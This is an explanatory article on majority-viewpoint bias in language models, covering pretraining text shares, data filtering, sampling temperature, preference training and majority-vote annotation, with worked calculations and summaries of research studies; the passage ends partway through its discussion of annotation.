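# Majority-Viewpoint Bias in Language Models and the Limits of Majority Voting

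## What is majority-viewpoint bias?

Majority-viewpoint bias is a language model's tendency to express the dominant view on a question out of proportion to the share of people who hold it, or to leave out other views. A language model is a program that generates text, such as those behind the chat assistants ChatGPT and Claude. The bias matters mainly for questions on which people disagree, such as what a city should do about traffic or whether a joke is offensive. An assistant asked such a question a hundred times may give much the same answer each time, whereas a hundred people would disagree. The bias comes partly from the text that models learn from and partly from developers' common practice of using a majority vote to settle disagreements among the people who label their data.

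### How people's views get into a model

In pretraining, one stage of building a language model, developers use a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, to train the model to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Given "The city should close its centre to", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true or how many people would agree with it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on AI in public deliberation, reports that when wordings carry different social or ideological overtones, models disproportionately pick the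 one more frequent in their training data.

A model at this stage is called a base model. It continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question instead of answering it. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares base models with their later versions on survey questions. To get answers from a base model, the paper presents each question as a dialogue between an interviewer and a participant, and the model writes the participant's reply.

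Developers turn a base model into an assistant, called a post-trained model, by training it further on demonstrations of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. The usual way of using preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) breaks RLHF into three steps. First, developers show people pairs of model responses and record which one they prefer. Next, they use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each response a single score predicting how much people will like it. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

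The people who compare responses are called annotators, as are people who label data for other purposes, such as marking posts as hateful or harmless. Developers mostly want one label per item, called the gold label, which they treat as correct in training and testing. If several annotators have labelled an item, a majority vote decides its gold label. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a benchmark of harmful social media posts about US elections, three people judged every post for each category of harm, and the majority's judgement became the ground truth. Preference data can rest on even fewer judgements. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), major public preference datasets have either a single annotator or a single consensus label.

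Developers also use gold labels to evaluate finished models. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that models may reproduce a majority perspective when developers both train and evaluate them on merged labels. The evaluation would not reveal this bias, because a model that gives the majority's answer on every item gets a perfect score.

Several groups of people thus influence a model. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) include the writers of the web text, many of whom do not know that developers use it; the annotators; the developers, who choose the data and quality filters; and the end users, who have little control over the design. They add that a project manager or paying client, rather than the annotators, often chooses which values the labels serve.

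### Three majorities

Because these groups differ, "the majority view" can refer to at least three things. The text majority is the view that appears most often in the training text. The annotator majority is the view that most of an item's annotators chose. The population majority is the view that most people hold in a specified population, such as a city's residents, a country's adults, or a product's users.

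Suppose a city is deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. Of its residents, 55% say yes, 30% say yes with exemptions (such as for deliveries or people who cannot walk far), and 15% say no. The population majority is yes. This example is adapted from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), which uses slightly different hypothetical shares. Now suppose that a few angry drivers who post daily write most of the online text about the plan, so the text majority is no. A company then asks three annotators to choose the best answer, and two of them, who happen to have a parent with limited mobility, choose yes with exemptions. The three counts give three different winners even though nobody has made a mistake. A model that followed its training text would tell everyone no, spreading a view that 15% of residents hold.

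Training text and public opinion also differ in real data. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) used a survey that asked people whether they supported or opposed the court's decision in 32 US Supreme Court cases, with at least 1,500 respondents per case. They asked eight post-trained models the same questions, 30 times per case. They also searched five public collections of training data for documents about each case and had a language model rate how strongly each document supported the decision. Responses from two versions of OLMo, an open model whose training text researchers can search, correlated with the support in that text at 0.63 and 0.57 across the cases. Most of the eight models showed no significant correlation with surveyed opinion. GPT-4o and both OLMo versions correlated significantly more strongly with several of the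 text collections than with the surveyed groups.

Thirty-two cases is a small sample, and the automatic ratings matched human ones imperfectly (a rank correlation of 0.68 on 80 documents). A correlation across cases also means only that support rises and falls together, and the percentages could still be far apart. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's answers amount to an opinion poll.

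One of those cases shows how much the annotator majority depends on who the annotators are. The court had ruled that states could not prohibit in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. Of all respondents, 53.6% agreed with the ruling, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats. Suppose a developer draws three annotators at random and each reports their own opinion. Their majority opposes the ruling about 80% of the time if all three are Democrats, and supports it about 87% of the time if all three are Republicans. Even if the developer draws them from the whole public, the vote of three contradicts the population majority about 45% of the time by chance.

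Both problems occur in practice. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, note that a 2016 survey found US workers on Mechanical Turk, a large marketplace for annotation work, to be younger and more often white than the general population, and that small groups of annotators tend to differ more from the population's average. Capturing the range of beliefs about a single item takes dozens if not hundreds of annotators from the right population, according to *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), and most datasets use far fewer. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025), classifiers for offensive language performed worse when their training labels came from an unrepresentative pool of annotators, though statistical weighting recovered some of the loss.

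The majority label may also not represent the views of the annotators who produced it. In one dataset examined in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021), 27 of the 82 annotators had very low agreement with the majority label for "disgust".

### Putting a number on the bias

Suppose we ask three models the question about car-free streets in the invented city. The always-yes model answers "yes", the most popular answer, every time. The sampling model answers "yes" in 55% of conversations, "yes, with exemptions" in 30% and "no" in 15%. The describing model sets out all three positions in every answer.

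The always-yes model shows majority-viewpoint bias in both senses because it overstates one view and omits the other two. The sampling model gets the proportions right across many conversations, but each resident who asks it hears only one view. The describing model informs each resident about the disagreement, but if it gives the three positions equal room, it doesn't show that more than half the city holds one of them. Researchers use the term distributional pluralism for matching the proportions of views, as the sampling model does, and Overton pluralism for describing the different views in each answer, as the describing model does. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from whatever perspective the user specifies.

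For models that give one answer at a time, a simple measure of the gap is total variation distance. Write P(y) for the share of the model's answers that are y, and Q(y) for the share of residents who give the answer y. Then

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left|P(y)-Q(y)\right|$$

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. The formula halves the sum because each misplaced answer is counted twice, once where there is one too many and once where there is one too few. For the always-yes model, the differences are |1 − 0.55| = 0.45, |0 − 0.30| = 0.30 and |0 − 0.15| = 0.15. They add up to 0.90, so the distance is 0.45, which means that 45 of every 100 of the model's answers would have to change to match the city.

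| Model's behaviour | Yes | Yes, with exemptions | No | Distance from residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples in the residents' proportions | 55% | 30% | 15% | 0 |
| Never says no | 65% | 35% | 0% | 0.15 |
| Picks among the three evenly | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.22 |
| Always says yes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Always says no | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.85 |

Slocum and colleagues give an example close to the always-yes model. In their hypothetical survey on reducing income inequality, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, and 20%, 15% and 10% choose three other policies. The model gives a higher minimum wage a probability of 99%. The distance is 0.44, regardless of how the model divides the remaining 1%.

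The table also shows a weakness of the measure. The model that never answers no is closer to the residents than the one that picks evenly, although it leaves out the view of 15% of them. Wu and Bodhwani make this point with a similar case, and describe a worse one. In it, a population consists of two equally large groups, one favouring an option by 80% to 20% and the other opposing it by the same margin. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions has a distance of 0 for the population as a whole but 0.6 for each group. A small distance may also mean nothing because the target itself is uncertain: a survey of 100 residents would estimate the figure of 55% only to within about ten points either way. The measure does not fit the describing model, because each of its answers contains every option. For that model, one has to count which of the residents' views appear.

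A model that always gives the same answer is not necessarily biased. If 97% of residents wanted more car-free streets, the always-yes model would have a distance of 0.03. Wu and Bodhwani write that a concentrated distribution may be "entirely appropriate" where the population strongly agrees.

### Factual and contested questions

All of this assumes the residents' opinions are the right target, which is true only for some questions. Evidence can establish the correct answer to a factual question. On contested questions, informed people disagree, often because they weigh the same facts differently.

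On a factual question, we should measure a model's accuracy rather than how closely it matches the population. If 30% of people believed that antibiotics kill viruses, a model that sampled answers in proportion would misinform 30% of its users, even though it would match public opinion exactly, with a distance of 0. A model that always gave the majority's answer would do better here because the majority is right, but where most people hold a misconception, it would misinform every user. On a contested question, accuracy can't justify always giving the majority's answer. The 45% of residents who did not simply say yes were not mistaken, so a model that drops their answers removes opinions without correcting any errors.

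*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) expresses the difference in a short equation:

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

Here μ_ij is the label annotator i believes is right for item j, μ_j is what the annotators share, and δ_ij is that annotator's own interpretation. The label the annotator records may also contain measurement error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* lists sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and technical faults as sources of such error, and reserves the term human label variation for the differences that remain. On a purely factual item, δ should be zero for everyone, so any disagreement is error and a vote can help to cancel it. On a contested item, the vote cancels δ along with the error. A two-to-one split looks the same in both cases, so the tally doesn't show whether the vote has also removed differences in interpretation.

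Researchers disagree about when to use majority voting. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* defends it as particularly effective when annotators vary in expertise or when tasks are subjective. The point about expertise is sound, because annotators can be wrong in those cases. The point about subjective tasks is much weaker. Fleisig and colleagues argue that when reasonable people fully understand a task and still disagree, the ground truth is undefined, so a vote has no correct answer to recover. But not every disagreement reflects a difference in values. Raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random noise, in which case leaning towards the majority does some good.

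AI companies' published rules for their models make a similar distinction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) directs the assistant to answer "Is the Earth flat?" from the strongest scientific evidence, and to answer "Should euthanasia be legal?" with context and varying perspectives but no stance. It also forbids false neutrality, so the assistant should just say yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models, Askell and Carlsmith want several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and factual accuracy throughout. Both documents describe intended behavior, which may differ from how models actually behave. They also leave open how to treat a popular view with little evidence behind it, since OpenAI wants each view to get attention in proportion to both its acceptance and its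 evidential support.

Many questions involve both facts and values. Evidence can settle whether car-free streets reduce shops' takings or push traffic into neighbouring districts, even if most residents have guessed wrong, but it can't settle whether a quieter centre is worth a longer drive. Fleisig and colleagues report that the distinction is unclear even in tasks that look purely factual, such as labelling photographs, where annotators have disagreed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird".

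## How does pretraining make some viewpoints dominant?

A view's share of the training text depends partly on how many people hold it. It also depends on how much those people write, and on how much of their writing developers collect and keep. Suppose a share $\pi_v$ of people hold view $v$, they write $n_v$ posts each on average, and a fraction $r_v$ of those posts ends up in the training set. The view's share of the text is then

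$$q_v = \frac{\pi_v\, n_v\, r_v}{\sum_u \pi_u\, n_u\, r_u}$$

In the city deciding about car-free streets, 55% of residents are in favor, 30% want exemptions and 15% are opposed. If opponents write 20 posts each and everyone else writes one, every 100 residents produce 55 posts in favor, 30 for exemptions and 300 against, so opponents write 78% of the posts. Filtering could make this imbalance worse or partly correct it. A filter that happened to remove nine in ten of the opponents' posts would lower their share to 26%.

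### Who writes the text, and what filters remove

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that every stage of data collection favours people whose views are already dominant. Internet users are disproportionately young and from developed countries. The training data for OpenAI's GPT-2 came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that between 8.8% and 15% were women or girls. Some people who received death threats on Twitter had their accounts suspended while the senders kept theirs. People who leave such sites may start their own blogs, but web crawlers are less likely to find blogs that few other sites link to.

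Website ownership also affects which viewpoints dominate. *AboutMe* (2024), which studied websites using their authors' descriptions of themselves, found that most belonged to organisations. Most of the individual owners worked in creative or media-related occupations.

Developers then filter the collected pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to pick out web pages resembling Wikipedia articles, books and pages linked from Reddit. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, another large web dataset, excludes every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. Bender and colleagues point out that the list includes "twink", a slang word among gay men, so the filter removes pages by and for LGBTQ people as well as pornography.

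Bender and colleagues give stronger evidence about who writes the training text than about what those writers think. They conclude that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the text than among the public, but most of their evidence concerns the writers' age, sex and location and the platforms' practices. These don't determine a writer's opinions. A young man on Reddit, for example, could hold any view on car-free streets. Bender and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody had measured what else GPT-3's filter removed.

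In a later audit, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), one word list removed between 1% and 4.2% of the mentions of named entities (people, places and organisations), while filters that compare whole documents removed between 11.2% and 44.6% of content. The choice of word list also affected which passages were removed. Filters for "quality" kept most of the toxic text, so a developer who relies on one to remove hateful views will still have most of those views in the data.

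*Data Caricatures* (2025) evaluates 16 filters, some of which still treat resemblance to Wikipedia and books as quality, while others use a language model's ratings. The FineWeb-Edu dataset, described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), was built with the newer kind. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 460,000 web pages for educational quality, and a classifier trained on those scores cut 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Models trained on the filtered data did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, which explains the appeal of such filters. But those tests have correct answers, so they can't show whether the filter removed a contested view.

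A single institution can also greatly increase the number of posts expressing a view. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for overlaps with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found overlaps in 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because the wording had spread across the web. Each copy adds as much to a view's share of the text as an independent opinion would.

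### Why a model matches its text

Pretraining reproduces these shares because of the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. Consider one context, such as the question "Should the city expand its car-free streets?", and let q(y) be the proportion of times that answer y follows it in the training text. The model gives that answer a probability p(y). Whenever the text continues with y, the loss is −ln p(y), which is small if the model gave y a high probability. The average of this loss over the text is the cross-entropy:

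$$H(q,p) = -\sum_y q(y)\,\ln p(y)$$

To find the best p, compare its loss with that of a model for which p = q:

$$H(q,p)-H(q,q) = -\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \;\ge\; -\sum_y q(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}-1\right) = 0$$

The inequality holds because ln t is never greater than t − 1, and the last expression is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Since ln t equals t − 1 only at t = 1, the loss is lowest when p(y) = q(y) for every answer.

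In the city where opponents write 78% of the text, a model that matches the text (14% yes, 8% yes with exemptions, 78% no) has a loss of 0.67. A model that matches the residents' actual shares has a loss of 1.66, and one that assigns 98% to no and splits the rest evenly has a loss of 1.03. Training therefore pushes the model away from both public opinion and unanimity. Because the loss doesn't include the residents' shares, neither more training nor a larger model can recover them.

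The result assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly and has plenty of text for each context. Real contexts rarely repeat word for word, so a model has to generalise from similar ones, and it learns how common each answer is in each kind of context. It might answer the same question "no" under a motoring forum's header and "yes" under a cycling magazine's.

Experiments have also found that frequency alone doesn't determine which version of a claim a model prefers. *Formality is Favored* (2024) reports that models trained on ten styles of text with conflicting details about the same characters favoured the details given in the style of scientific reports and Wikipedia. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one, and that the training objective doesn't obviously explain this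 when both are equally frequent. Both papers deal with facts, where one version may fit better with the rest of the text. There is less reason to expect a minority opinion to have this advantage.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test, using opinions. The researchers further trained three base models on answers to survey questions that divided two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Even with ordinary training on example answers, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, the models sided with the more common group more often than its share of the examples. The excess remained when the researchers used the models' full probabilities instead of their top answers, so it did not come from how they picked an answer. Each training set came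 from at most 200 survey questions, which is very different from pretraining on trillions of tokens. Still, the result means that actual training can miss the target p = q, here in the majority's favour.

### How sampling turns a lead into near-unanimity

A model that matched its text perfectly could still give almost everyone the same answer, depending on how the software picks from its probabilities. Suppose the text happened to match the residents, so that the model gives the three answers 55%, 30% and 15%. The temperature setting, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

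$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_z p(z)^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2. The squares are 0.3025, 0.09 and 0.0225, which add up to 0.415. Dividing each square by this total gives 73%, 22% and 5%. At 0.25, the power is 4 and the gaps widen further. Greedy decoding, the limit as the temperature approaches zero, always picks the most likely option.

| Temperature | Yes | Yes, with exemptions | No | Distance from residents |
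|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 33% | 23% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 55% | 30% | 15% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 22% | 5% | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 91% | 8% | 1% | 0.36 |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.45 |

At a temperature of 0.25, the opponents' view has fallen from about one answer in seven to one in 200, although the model's probabilities haven't changed. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable answer, however small its lead, so an answer at 34% would beat two others at 33% every time. Raising the temperature above 1 has the opposite effect, and small minorities appear more often than the model's probabilities would imply.

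Another common setting, top-p sampling, keeps the most likely options until their combined probability reaches a threshold and drops the rest. "Yes" and "yes, with exemptions" have a combined probability of 85%, so with a threshold of 80%, the model never answers "no".

These calculations treat each view as a single option, but the software applies the settings to one token at a time, so the most popular view may not win. Suppose residents in favour begin their answers with "Yes" (20%), "Absolutely" (20%) or "Definitely" (15%), while everyone who wants exemptions begins with "Only" (30%). Greedy decoding picks "Only", so every user gets the view held by 30% of residents, even though 55% are in favour.

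Developers and users can avoid this kind of concentration by sampling at a temperature of 1. That works less well for assistants, because preference training concentrates the probabilities themselves.

### Whether training learns the majority first

The cross-entropy result describes where training ends up if it runs long enough. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens before then. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The paper splits the loss into a part from the majority's examples and a part from the minority's. If the minority's part is small, the direction that reduces the total fastest is almost the same as the one that reduces the majority's part fastest, so the model mostly learns from the majority's examples early in training.

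They call a model "stereotypical" if it fits only the majority's examples. Under certain conditions on the loss, they prove that each such model has nearly the same parameters as a model that fits all the data. The two differ only in what concerns the minority. The loss slopes very gently between them, so the last stretch of training is slow.

Their simplest example has one adjustable number, x. The majority's loss is x²/2, which is lowest at 0, and the minority's is δ(x − c)²/2, which is lowest at c, where δ is a small weight. The total is lowest at

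$$x = \frac{\delta}{1+\delta}\,c$$

With δ = 0.01, a step size of 0.01 and a start at −2c, gradient descent takes about 525 steps to reach 0, where it fits only the majority. It takes about 230 more steps to cover 90% of the remaining distance to the end point, which is itself only 1% of the way from 0 to c. Full training fits the dataset as it is, so a group with little weight in the data still has little influence.

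The delays were large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers cut one class to 1% of its usual size. A standard image-recognition network got almost none of that class right for about 60 passes through the data. It took nearly four times as long to reach 90% accuracy on that class as to reach 90% overall. In US census records, where high-income women made up 3% of the training set, the same accuracy on that group took about five times as long. Larger networks needed less extra training, but they still needed some.

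All of these experiments used images or tables, not language models. Each photograph in a rare class is a separate input with a correct label, whereas a contested question is a single input with several answers. The loss for that question pulls the probabilities towards 55%, 30% and 15% from the beginning, so the model doesn't have to start by giving the majority answer all the probability. The result seems more relevant to a minority whose views appear in their own contexts, such as a small community's forum. A model with too little training on that forum's text might continue its posts with the majority's opinions.

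### Do models' stances follow their training text?

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared training text and models directly. They chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families with public and largely separate training data. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets and used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

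| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Demonstrations | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
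| Preferences | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.66 to 6.29. The highest ratio in the pretraining datasets was 2.55, and the ratios above that came from the much smaller post-training sets. Heavy filtering probably didn't cause the lean, since The Pile and RefinedWeb, which Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated datasets, had the highest ratios among the pretraining sets.

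They then measured stances on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. To measure the stance of the text, they had another language model count the documents supporting each policy (S) and opposing it (O), then calculated (S − O)/(S + O). In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, a stance of 0.59. On law and order, 705 were in support and 919 were opposed, a stance of −0.13. To measure the models' stances, they used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They gave the models each statement in 72 versions, 30 times per version at a temperature of 1.

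Across seven pairings of a model with a dataset, the stances of the models and their training data had an average correlation of 0.88. OLMo's base model had correlations of 0.92 and 0.91 with its two pretraining datasets, and Falcon had a correlation of 0.88 with RefinedWeb. Pythia's correlation with The Pile was 0.66 and not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the model's many invalid answers. The other three pairings compared post-trained versions of OLMo with post-training data and had correlations of 0.93 to 0.96.

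This is good evidence that a model's stances resemble those in its text, but weaker evidence that the text caused them. Each correlation is based on only eight issues, so the uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval for Falcon of 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven pairings involve OLMo. The stances in the pretraining datasets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. Falcon's answers would therefore probably correlate well with OLMo's training text too, so these correlations can't identify a model's own data as the source of its stances. As with the Supreme Court cases, a high correlation also doesn't show that the stances are equally strong.

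The measurements rely on language models to classify documents. On news articles with human labels, the models correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so they may have undercounted left-leaning documents. The stance classifications were tested on 200 documents, on which two human annotators agreed only moderately. As a separate check, Ceron and colleagues counted articles from known news outlets and found that 80% to 86% came from left-leaning ones. But 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79%) were classed as left-leaning, so the makeup of the list accounts for much of that result.

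They also did not compare the text with public opinion. A two-to-one ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning political documents would misrepresent an evenly divided population but not one that leans left by the same margin, and only survey comparisons can show whether the text is representative.

### What happens when researchers change the text

Experiments provide better evidence about causes. Waight and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text, on one of three collections: news scripted by the Chinese state, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random Chinese web pages. Each version then received the same kind of English post-training and answered 144 prompts about China's leaders, institutions and political system. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable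 to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two collections had weaker effects, so additional Chinese text alone does not explain the shift.

The 80% measures how often the answers were more favourable, not how much more favourable they were, but some changes were large. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the one trained on random web pages said yes. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles said that China was a democratic country.

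The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages that share its characters, as one would expect if models learn different mixes of views for different contexts. Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions on other subjects, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time.

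Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, trained copies of the open model Qwen3-8B on 52,304 articles covering the same topics from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia generated by xAI's Grok model. They then had the copies debate simulated users. The Wikipedia version accepted left-wing users' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often than right-wing users' arguments, after statistical adjustment. The Grokipedia version accepted left-wing users' arguments 1.2 points less often. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia. The experiment measured how readily a model accepts a user's argument, which may differ from the view it gives when asked directly.

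Both experiments added text to models that had already finished pretraining, and text added at the end may influence a model more than the same text mixed in from the beginning. A full test of the cross-entropy result would require training models from scratch on text with known shares of each view and checking whether their answers match those shares. Waight and colleagues consider training many large models this way prohibitively expensive.

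*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes several small models trained from scratch on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one of them produced a hostile stereotype, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The models can therefore reproduce the prejudices of their training text, but the paper quotes only one such prompt, and that prompt raised the topic, so we can't tell how often they would do this unprompted.

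## What is lost when annotators' labels are settled by majority vote?

A majority vote keeps one label for each item and throws away the others. If two annotators call a comment harmless and a third calls it offensive, its gold label is "harmless", just as if all three had agreed. Anyone who later trains or tests a model on the dataset can't see that someone objected, who it was or why. A vote can remove a view from the data entirely, whereas uneven pretraining text makes some views less common.

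### Why developers vote

Voting makes sense if every item has one true label and annotators who miss it have made a mistake. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, built a statistical model on that assumption. They were working on patient records, where observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true answer. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, describe how the model looks for the error rates that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Let y_ij be the label that annotator j gave item i, π_t the share of items whose true label is t, and e_j(y | t) the probability that annotator j records y when the true label is t. The probability of all the recorded labels together is then

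$$L = \prod_i \left( \sum_t \pi_t \prod_j e_j(y_{ij}\mid t) \right)$$

The sum covers every possible true label because the real one is unknown. In practice, the calculation starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority's. It then estimates how often each annotator departs from that guess and updates the labels, giving more weight to annotators who seem more accurate. These two steps repeat until the estimates stabilize.

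This weighting can overturn a majority. Suppose half of all patients have a condition, one doctor diagnoses it correctly 95% of the time, and two others are right 60% of the time. The first doctor says a patient has it, and the other two say the patient doesn't. The probability of those three answers is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 if the patient has the condition and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 if not. The probability that the patient has it is therefore 89%, even though two of the three doctors said no.

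On a contested question, the same weighting can do harm. Annotators who consistently object to a kind of joke that most people accept will keep disagreeing with the first guess. The model then assigns them a high error rate, so their objections count for even less in the next round than they would in a simple vote.

Cheap online labour made pooling labels routine. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk to repeat five language tasks that experts had already done, with ten workers per item. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82. The average of four workers' ratings of the emotions in news headlines was typically as close to the experts' ratings as a single expert's was. Majority votes matched the experts' labels 89.7% of the time on whether one sentence follows from another, 94% on which of two events came first, and 99.4% on which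 sense of "president" a text used, where the only mismatch was the expert's mistake.

Those are strong results for tasks with correct answers. They show less about emotion, where Snow and colleagues used the experts' ratings as the standard. Workers who agree with the experts on average may still differ among themselves for good reasons. Even by that standard, ten workers' pooled ratings of fear fell slightly short of one expert's.

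Convenience also helped majority voting spread. According to *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026), standard training code was written for one correct answer per example and annotation platforms produced one label per item, so most developers inherited the convention. Replacing the single answer with the share of annotators who chose each label takes a one-line change to the code.

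### The challenge to a single true label

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) attacked the assumption that each example has one correct label. They asked crowd workers which relation a medical sentence expressed between two terms. One sentence said that patients given gadolinium agents showed signs of a fibrosis. Some workers chose "cause" and others "side effect", and either is a reasonable reading. Workers also disagreed about a sentence saying that, with antibiotics in short supply, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. A reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't say so. When another sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, all the workers agreed. The amount of disagreement indicated how clear each sentence was, and a majority label would have hidden this.

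Aroyo and Welty found that more detailed instructions, the usual remedy for disagreement, raised agreement without improving the labels, because they forced annotators to make choices they didn't necessarily think were valid. Under one set of official guidelines, which treated geographic relations as permanent, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky leaving Washington to escape the chaos counts as placing her in Washington.

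Aroyo and Welty go too far when they conclude that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". Some sentences have two reasonable readings, but that doesn't mean they all do. Aroyo and Welty assume this themselves in their quality control, which classifies workers as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and generally agree with no other worker. The test is sensible because people who share a minority view will tend to agree with one another.

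*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) makes a more careful version of the argument and introduces the term "human label variation". Plank accepts a majority label where people largely agree, as on the capital of Italy, but rejects it for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. She also notes that most papers proposing ways to learn from disagreement still tested their models against gold labels, so models scored higher when they gave the majority's answer.

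### Why hiring more annotators can make it worse

Suppose that 20% of a large pool of annotators find a comment offensive and the rest do not. A developer picks an odd number of annotators, n, at random and takes the majority label. The probability that this label is "offensive" is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{\,n-k}$$

With three annotators, the chance that exactly two find it offensive is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096, and the chance that all three do is 0.2³ = 0.008, so the chance that a majority does is 10.4%.

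| Annotators per comment | At least one finds it offensive | Majority label is "offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 91.4% | 1.2% |

A larger panel is more likely to include someone who objects, but its majority label is less likely to reflect the objection. With eleven annotators, the developer has almost certainly collected at least one "offensive" judgment, and the vote almost certainly discards it. If the developer kept the counts instead, a larger panel would give a better estimate of the share who object, which here is 20%.

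Majority voting also underrepresents the views of minorities close to half the pool, though less severely. If 40% of the pool find the comment offensive, a panel of three labels it offensive 35% of the time and a panel of eleven 25% of the time. An unrepresentative pool makes this worse. If the people who would object make up 20% of the public but only 5% of the platform's workers, a panel of three labels the comment offensive 0.7% of the time.

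If the 20% had misread the comment, these figures would be a good argument for majority voting. Jury theorems specify when that argument holds.

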